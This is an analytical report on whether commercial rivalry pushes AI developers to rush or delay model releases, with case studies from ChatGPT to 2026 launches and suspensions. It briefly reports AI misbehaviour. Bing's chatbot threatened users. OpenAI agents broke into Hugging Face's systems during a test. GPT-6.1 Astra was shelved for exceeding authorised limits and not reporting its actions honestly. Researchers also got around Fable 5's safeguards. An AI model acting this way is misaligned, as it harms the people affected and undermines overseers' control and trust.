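Some employees push their companies in the other direction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter. That is equal to about 5% of the 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers Zeki tracks at ten companies, though some signatories may not be in that group. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, so the number doesn't show how many people would quit over a rushed release.

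Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before he would have received any of its shares. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Giving up those shares makes his concern more credible, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his resignation is not evidence that it had rushed a release. He feared that it would compromise safety, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and said the company did not yet have a plan for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

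Researchers who are hard to replace could slow a release by threatening to leave together. Resigning one at a time may have the opposite effect, because the company loses people who would have argued for more testing and keeps those more comfortable with its pace.

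## Launches that were hurried to answer a rival

Usage and hiring data show what a developer might lose by launching late, but not whether anyone has changed a release date for that reason. People who took part in the decisions can say more about why they were made. Staff at OpenAI and Google have described several launches to reporters, and in May 2026 some of OpenAI's former leaders also testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the trial over Elon Musk's claim that the company had violated its charitable mission.

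### ChatGPT

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing GPT-4, which it planned to release early the next year. In mid-November, executives gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot that used an older model, the New York Times reported in February 2023. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also hoped that user feedback would help them improve GPT-4.

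OpenAI's leaders have given other reasons for releasing ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release it, OODA Loop reported. The company was short of chips and saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses, but Altman favoured "just trying it". Greg Brockman later told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had liked the chatbot much, according to Willison (2025).

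Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have feared that a rival would upstage it and still expected little from ChatGPT. But executives who expected so little probably didn't think the launch would decide a race.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said that in 2022 the chatbot still had too many problems to release (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

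OpenAI's board had little say in the launch. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Tasha McCauley, another former member, testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Neither witness is neutral, since Zilis has children with Musk and works for one of his companies, and McCauley was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. They agree that the board was not informed, but Altman may have skipped it because he was in a hurry or because he thought the launch was minor.

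### Bard and Bing

ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red" and scramble to release a chatbot called Bard, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After reporters noticed the error, Alphabet's share price fell sharply.

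Google hurried the announcement of Bard more than the product, since it didn't open Bard to the public until 21 March. An employee could have found the error with a search engine in a few minutes, so avoiding it wouldn't have taken months of extra testing.

Microsoft was trying to take search users from Google when it launched its Bing chatbot. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because in long conversations the chatbot had threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. A longer private test might have exposed this behaviour if the testers had talked to the chatbot for hours, as some early users did.

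### Skipped reviews in the Musk trial

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board approved the model. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the same incident at the trial. Microsoft's admission makes this one of the best-supported examples of a skipped review. The incident shows commercial haste, but the testimony does not link the test to a particular rival's launch.

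Other evidence from the trial has the same limitation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Altman had once falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Particle News. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but he presented this to an expert witness as something he still had to prove, Piedmont Exedra reported.

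The judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. So the witnesses talked mostly about Altman's honesty and OpenAI's mission, and had little reason to explain why OpenAI chose particular launch dates.

### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present new AI features at its annual developer conference, Google I/O. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), which draws on interviews with current and former employees, reports that OpenAI picked the date to draw attention away from Google. Google tried something similar by posting a video of its own new assistant about 45 minutes before OpenAI's event, according to *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder* (Search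 Engine Roundtable, 2024).

The fixed date left safety teams nine days to assess the model, and some staff worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked, even when commercial teams objected, but this time she said the date could not change. Her different response this time is strong evidence that Google's event influenced the decision.

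The Washington Post had reported a few months earlier that the tests took one week. Three anonymous sources told the paper that staff had felt pressure to rush, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A member of the team that ran the tests gave the Post a more favourable account. In April, he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. He said a week was enough to complete the tests. Although he was defending the company, he admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

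The rush was partly due to inexperience. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons. A team using a new procedure may run short of time even without pressure from a rival.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates the model low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. Kahn and colleagues reported that after the launch, a safety researcher found signs that the persuasion risk might be high. OpenAI's rules did not allow it to release a high-risk model. The company replied that the later tests used a flawed method and that GPT-4o was a medium risk. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff were still arguing about the result when millions of people were already using the model.

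OpenAI told the Post that it "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", and told Kahn and colleagues that its release dates depend only on its own safety and readiness processes. The second claim is hard to reconcile with its launch the day before Google's event.

Lawsuits have since repeated the story, but they add little evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. To support this, the complaint cites the remark about the launch party that the Post published two years earlier. Neither of the 2024 articles mentions a plan for months of testing.

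The tests that week also looked for different dangers from those in the Raine case. Another month of checking whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon might have revealed nothing about how it talks to a suicidal teenager. Delaying the launch would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to study such conversations.

OpenAI may not have needed to release GPT-4o on 13 May to compete with Google's announcements. It held back some of the model's audio and video features for further safety work, and the demonstration still impressed people. It could perhaps have demonstrated the whole model that day and released it a few weeks later.

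### How investors hurried o1

OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024, while the company was raising money. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release it almost as soon as training ended, largely to prove to investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, but Altman overruled them. Staff were still refining the model's answers weeks after the launch, a step OpenAI normally finishes before release.

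The account of Altman's motive is more direct evidence of pressure from investors than the dates of launches and funding rounds, but it comes from one anonymous source. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee said that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its safety testers only days with a new model, sometimes less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and one of them was still testing models for OpenAI. They blamed competition, but they described a general change rather than one launch, so their account doesn't show which rival,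 if any, affected a particular launch date.

OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, citing automated tools and tests on nearly finished models. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

Better tools and earlier testing could explain part of the reduction in testing time. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that starts testing before the model is finished needs less time at the end, though it must still check that the final changes didn't introduce new problems. OpenAI also spent part of GPT-4's six months making the model behave better, so that figure overstates the time it spent on testing.

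A simple model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) helps show how much better the tools would have to be. It describes tests that estimate how dangerous an AI system is from the most dangerous behavior they detect, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance that they miss a system that has crossed a danger threshold is e^(−rd), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the system is beyond the threshold.

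Suppose six months of tests would miss a particular danger 5% of the time, so rd is about 3. If sensitivity rises in proportion to testing time, one week with the same tools would miss the danger 89% of the time. The tools would have to be 26 times as productive to bring the miss rate back to 5%.

The assumption about time is too pessimistic for automated tests, which a developer with enough chips can run all at once. It is more realistic for work that depends on people, such as experts trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model over several weeks. So OpenAI's explanation is plausible for only some tests. To judge it, an outsider would need to know which tests the company shortened and how many problems testers used to find after the first week.

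Bova and colleagues also argue that competition can stop developers from acting on test results, even when the tests are good. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o dealt with this problem better than extra testing time would have, because it gave the company a way to keep its launch date without releasing a dangerous model.

### The code red of December 2025

On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and said OpenAI was at "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Goldman, who cites the technology site The Information. Bloomberg confirmed the memo through its own sources (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025).

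OpenAI paused work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Altman wrote that the company would delay these projects rather than scrap them. Asianet Newsable reported that teams working on ChatGPT were to hold daily calls and that OpenAI encouraged other staff to join those teams temporarily.

Advertising would have brought in money from the many people who use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI put it off to keep its users, which suggests that it feared losing them more than a weak quarter. Goldman notes that OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, and investors might have worried about a shrinking audience.

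OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward because of its competitors, according to a Verge report summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*. 9to5Mac reported that The Verge gave 9 December as the target. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5.

OpenAI denied that it had rushed GPT-5.2. Its executives said the model was not a response to Gemini 3 and that they had worked on it for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that some customers had been testing the model for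 several weeks, so a working version must have existed before the code red memo.

OpenAI clearly didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, but Simo and The Verge's sources disagree about whether the code red moved the launch. The sources named the right week before OpenAI had announced anything, so they probably knew the schedule, though they may have known less about the reasons for it.

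If The Verge was right, OpenAI moved the launch by less than three weeks, because only 20 days were left in December. That fits the earlier conclusion that when two developers with nearly finished models try to preempt each other, launch dates change by days or weeks. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees wanted more time to improve the model, but that is not evidence that anyone cut safety tests. Axios reported that OpenAI also postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT from December to early 2026 because it was still working on how to identify teenagers. OpenAI could therefore delay a feature for safety reasons even during a code red.

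### Why these cases are not typical

Staff usually have more reason to call a reporter when they think their company rushed a launch than when they asked for two more weeks and got them. Murati's earlier delays became public only because Kahn and colleagues mentioned them in an article about a launch she did not delay. The known cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often developers hurry.

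Most of the cases involve OpenAI. It may hurry more than its rivals, but an unusual number of its senior people have also left, and Musk's lawsuit forced several of them to testify. Anthropic and Google might look similar if as many of their former executives had spoken under oath.

Chance could explain some of the timing. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. If OpenAI released major models at random times, averaging one every 60 days (roughly its pace that autumn), it would have a 32% chance of releasing one in any 23-day period. GPT-4o is more convincing evidence that a rival influenced the timing, because people involved in the launch said OpenAI had chosen the date in advance to compete with Google's event.

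The motives behind 2026 launches such as Claude Opus 5.5 are harder to judge because inside accounts can take years to emerge. Former board members testified about ChatGPT three and a half years after its release.

Even a well-documented case doesn't show what would have happened without a rival. Accounts of GPT-4o's release show that Google's conference influenced the launch date and that safety staff wanted more time, but not that more time would have changed the model. The Post noted that the staff had expected the model to pass.

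### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competition into account. In April 2025, days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

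The argument for OpenAI's clause is that holding back a dangerous capability prevents less harm when people can already get it elsewhere. But a second dangerous system can still do damage, for example if it is cheaper or reaches more people. Each developer may also judge that its own adjustment adds little risk, although several together could add a lot.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This rule resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

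Outsiders can check OpenAI's rule more easily than Anthropic's, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI promised to announce any change it made in response. Anthropic's rule depends on the size of its lead, which depends partly on models that competitors have not released. Anthropic therefore has to estimate its lead, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain restraint that depends on their rivals only if they notice quickly when a rival speeds up. A rule with a public trigger better meets that condition.

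Neither rule requires a company to launch sooner, and Anthropic delayed training a model in November 2026 without the old pledge. But an unconditional promise helps staff who want more time, because they can hold their managers to it even when a rival is about to launch. Under the new policy, Anthropic's staff can do this only when the company is well ahead and has the least reason to rush.

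## Launches that were delayed or withheld

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held models back in 2026. If the pressure to release were overwhelming, they would have lost a great deal by doing so. Delays that a company chooses probably understate the usual loss, because managers are more likely to agree to a delay when they expect to lose little. Interruptions that a government imposes largely avoid this problem, and the US government caused two in June 2026.

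| Model | What held it back | Length | Best model still on general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own decision | 63 days, until a similar model came out | Claude Opus |
| Claude Fable 5 | US export controls | 18 days | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | A US government request | About five weeks at most | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's safety work | Unknown, but it came out 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about it | GPT-5.6 |
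| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own decision | OpenAI dropped the October release | GPT-6 Astra |

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model puts little of its revenue at risk.

### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could buy (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

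Anthropic's business grew quickly during those nine weeks. In April it overtook OpenAI in Ramp's customer data, Axios reported. In May its run rate passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, and investors valued the company at $965 billion. The publicity around a model that few people could use may even have helped it raise money. Anthropic was also short of chips, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers anyway.

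The delay did take staff away from other work, which sales figures don't show. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against cyberattacks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 the same month it confidentially filed for its IPO, so investors may have influenced the date, but the new safeguards could also explain it.

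### Why the US government suspended Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

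The order followed a complaint from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors and also a competitor. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic said the researchers had found only a narrow way around its safeguards, and that weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked before the launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. David Sacks, a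 White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

Neither account suggests that the order was related to Fable 5's sales. The suspension is therefore close to an experiment on what a developer loses when its best model becomes unavailable, although any loss could also partly reflect damage from the dispute to customers' trust in Anthropic's other models.

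The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the limits on Fable 5, and then rebounded, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

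Later spending data give a rough upper limit on the direct loss. In July, businesses on Ramp spent more than three times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to figures that Willison reproduces. They also spent more on Sonnet 4.6 than on Fable 5, so Fable 5 made up less than a fifth of their spending on Claude. At May's run rate, Anthropic's sales over 18 days come to about $2.3 billion. If Fable 5 would have had the same share of sales in June, Anthropic lost at most about $430 million, or 4% of its second-quarter revenue.

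Total sales had probably grown since May, which would raise that limit a little. But many customers must have used Opus 4.8 instead, so the actual loss was probably smaller. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic also offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June.

Few business customers seem to have left Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The July figure is a better test of whether customers left, because a company that paid on 1 June and cancelled two weeks later would still count as a June customer.

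The suspension may have deterred some new customers. Anthropic's share on Ramp rose by about four points a month between April and June, so July's increase was a clear slowdown, unless Ramp has since revised its earlier figures. But the suspension can't explain all of the slowdown. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a gain of only 0.34 points in August, when Fable 5 had been back for a month, and says that business adoption of AI had slowed overall.

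One other set of card data may show a temporary loss. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that Anthropic "retook" the lead in spending from OpenAI in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead in June. But Slash's customers may not be typical, and OpenAI could have moved ahead before the suspension began.

Investors also reacted mildly. Malwa reports in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* that a contract on Anthropic's future share price fell by 3.7%, but traders held only $8.6 million of these contracts. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order could make investors less enthusiastic about the IPO.

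The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to measure that risk in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) by comparing its forecasts from before and during the suspension. Its central estimate of Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its estimated chance of an IPO by then fell from about 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value, which it gave a 10% chance of being too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that the short suspension cost Anthropic little and that one lasting into 2027 could have cost it a great deal.

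Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. Even if the suspension had stopped all growth for 18 days and delayed all later growth by the same amount, third-quarter growth without it would have been about 70%, half the earlier rate. The real effect was probably much smaller, since Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes that quarter's operating loss to about $5 billion of short-term compute. Buying expensive compute at short notice suggests that Anthropic was more likely to be short of capacity than of customers.

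Anthropic later listed the suspension among the risks in its prospectus and warned that similar orders could harm its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's warning about "material revenue losses" referred instead to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

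Fable 5 was also less popular than its launch suggested. It cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and the cheaper Opus 5, released in late July, overtook it in business spending within weeks. The suspension therefore shows what Anthropic lost by going without an expensive top model, not what it would have lost without the models most of its customers used.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy. Officials were worried about what attackers might do with the model. The US government had never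 before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

Altman told staff about the request on 24 June, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, so the delay lasted about five weeks at most. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% between the end of June and mid-August, to more than $40 billion. The Financial Times attributed the increase to GPT-5.6.

That increase is worth about $200 million a week. If GPT-5.6 caused all of it, and sales would have jumped just as quickly after an earlier launch, a five-week delay would have cost OpenAI about $1 billion. This is an upper limit, because approved customers could already use the model and some of the growth would have happened without it. Customers still bought GPT-5.6 after the delay.

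The two interruptions overlapped, which was unusual and probably made both less costly. For about a week at the end of June, Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 and OpenAI couldn't freely sell GPT-5.6, so customers who wanted the best model had no better alternative. The cost might have been higher if only one company had been restricted while its closest rival was free to launch.

The government's actions may also have made early launches less attractive to developers. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. That risk makes a few more weeks of testing look less expensive, because testing reduces the chance of having to withdraw a model that customers already depend on.

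### OpenAI's pauses before GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each type of work before letting that work resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

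On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused development work over safety.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many projects involving Astra or cyber research were still on hold in mid-August.

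OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. It said its new monitoring adds computing work equal to roughly 20% of the model use it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this expense is ongoing.

OpenAI also delayed Astra's release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the slowdown, and a White House official said at the time that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to the administration. This delay was therefore OpenAI's own decision, unlike the one in June.

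No obvious loss of sales followed. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $40 billion in August to $50 billion in October, after Astra had gone on sale. Ramp found that OpenAI underperformed in business adoption in August, but it had also done so in July. A pause in training mostly affects models that would have come out months later, so these early figures probably don't include the full cost.

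OpenAI gave up some sales by limiting Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at launch. It regards selling AI for cyberdefense as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI could still sell Astra for everything else, and withholding one dangerous capability loses much less revenue than withholding a whole model, provided that the safeguards work.

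### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within those limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

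These flaws would have worried customers as well as safety researchers, because a business that lets an AI agent work with its files and accounts needs it to follow instructions and report honestly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared OpenAI's decision to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

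OpenAI made this decision in the middle of a funding round, when a strong launch would have been useful. It had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. But the shelved model was an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, a flagship that OpenAI had started rolling out only 25 days earlier and that customers had barely begun to use. OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in place of the one it shelved.

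The decision may still have shifted some spending to Anthropic in October. OpenAI also sought a lower valuation that month, but investors had enough other complaints that the missing model may have made no difference.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown and the launch of Opus 5.5

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed with him, and AI shares fell sharply. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

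In its launch announcement, summarised by Dagens PS, Anthropic addressed the apparent contradiction. It said the call applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. It also said that current safeguards would not be good enough for such models and that governments would need to play a larger part. Anthropic believed Opus 5.5 was not such a model.

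The distinction makes sense if the main danger is AI that improves itself without human help. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which can keep selling every model it has ready. Anthropic itself decides which side of the line a model falls on, and the line isn't sharp, since Claude already writes most of the company's code. A stronger Claude might also help Anthropic build the kind of model that Amodei wants the industry to approach slowly.

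thezvi points to a deeper conflict. On his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, the models Amodei wants to slow down are the ones his company says it needs most. That doesn't make the call insincere, but it explains why Anthropic wants its rivals to slow down at the same time. In models of pacing, too, a company that slows down alone gives up more than companies that slow down together.

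Some critics doubt such warnings change much. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that researchers' public warnings that month might partly be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' IPOs. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and called for government-led regulation.

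Anthropic's later behaviour somewhat supports its explanation. At the end of November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though its rivals had made no binding promise to do the same. By then, however, it had raised $117.6 billion and had Opus 5.5 to sell. In September, by contrast, it was near the end of a quarter of disappointing growth, and holding back Opus 5.5 might have cost it much of October's increase in sales.

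### Whether other products made the delays affordable

In every case in the table, the developer had another strong model on sale. The suspension of Fable 5 gives the best evidence that this mattered, because customers could move to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier, and the coding tool Claude Code ran on Opus and Sonnet models that the suspension order didn't affect.

If the government had shut off every Claude model for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $2.3 billion in direct sales, at least five times its estimated loss from Fable 5. The company could have covered that loss with its roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But its customers would have had to switch suppliers immediately, and some might not have returned. Anthropic kept its customers because its other models were still available.

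According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had a sluggish start to 2026 and recovered after it launched GPT-5.6. It had released GPT-5.4 in March, so its problem was not a lack of new models. Anthropic's growth slowed most in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was available but many users disliked the company's Opus models. A weak main product seems to have hurt both companies more than the lack of a top model did.

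A developer with a popular product can therefore probably delay its next model for several weeks without much harm to its business. None of the completed delays lasted much longer than two months, so they don't show what would happen if a company waited six months while its rivals kept launching. By then, its existing product might no longer be competitive.

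## How the pressure differs with a developer's source of money

A developer can afford to delay a model if it is already selling another strong one, or if it earns its money from something other than AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. DeepSeek relied until 2026 on money from its founder's hedge fund. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI sales and on investors. If commercial pressure drives release dates, these companies should time their releases differently.

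### What each source of money should predict

A company with large profits elsewhere doesn't need AI sales to pay for its chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion. Both should be able to hold back a disappointing model, and they are likely to hurry only when chatbots threaten their search or advertising business.

OpenAI has to satisfy both customers and investors, and it raises money often. It is likely to rush releases most before a funding round or when users start to leave.

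A newly listed company has just raised money, so it should need cash less urgently. But it has to publish results every quarter, and its share price can fall within hours of a rival's launch. In theory, either effect could be stronger.

A developer with a rich patron will probably release a model when the patron is satisfied with it. A developer with no product has no customers to lose, so it probably faces no sales pressure until its money runs low.

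### Releases, safety reports and skipped models

The table compares six developers in 2025, before xAI's parent company and Anthropic listed their shares. It counts new numbered versions of each developer's most capable model, which takes some judgment because companies number their models differently. The last column also covers 2026.

| Developer | Main source of money in 2025 | Releases in 2025 | When safety reports appeared | Model skipped or shelved |
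|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sales and investors | 5 | With all five models | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Sales and investors | 5 | With all five models | None known |
| xAI | Investors | 3 | About six weeks late for Grok 4 | Grok 3.5 |
| Google | Advertising | 3 | About three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Pro |
| Meta | Advertising | 1 | A short one with Llama 4 | Llama 4 Behemoth |
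| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 3 | About eight months late for R1 | R2, which the press expected |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that depended most on AI sales, released the most models. Google had its own chips and a huge research staff, so a lack of resources doesn't explain why it released fewer. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have split their progress into smaller steps. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that were preparing to go public, released three and four models with far less money.

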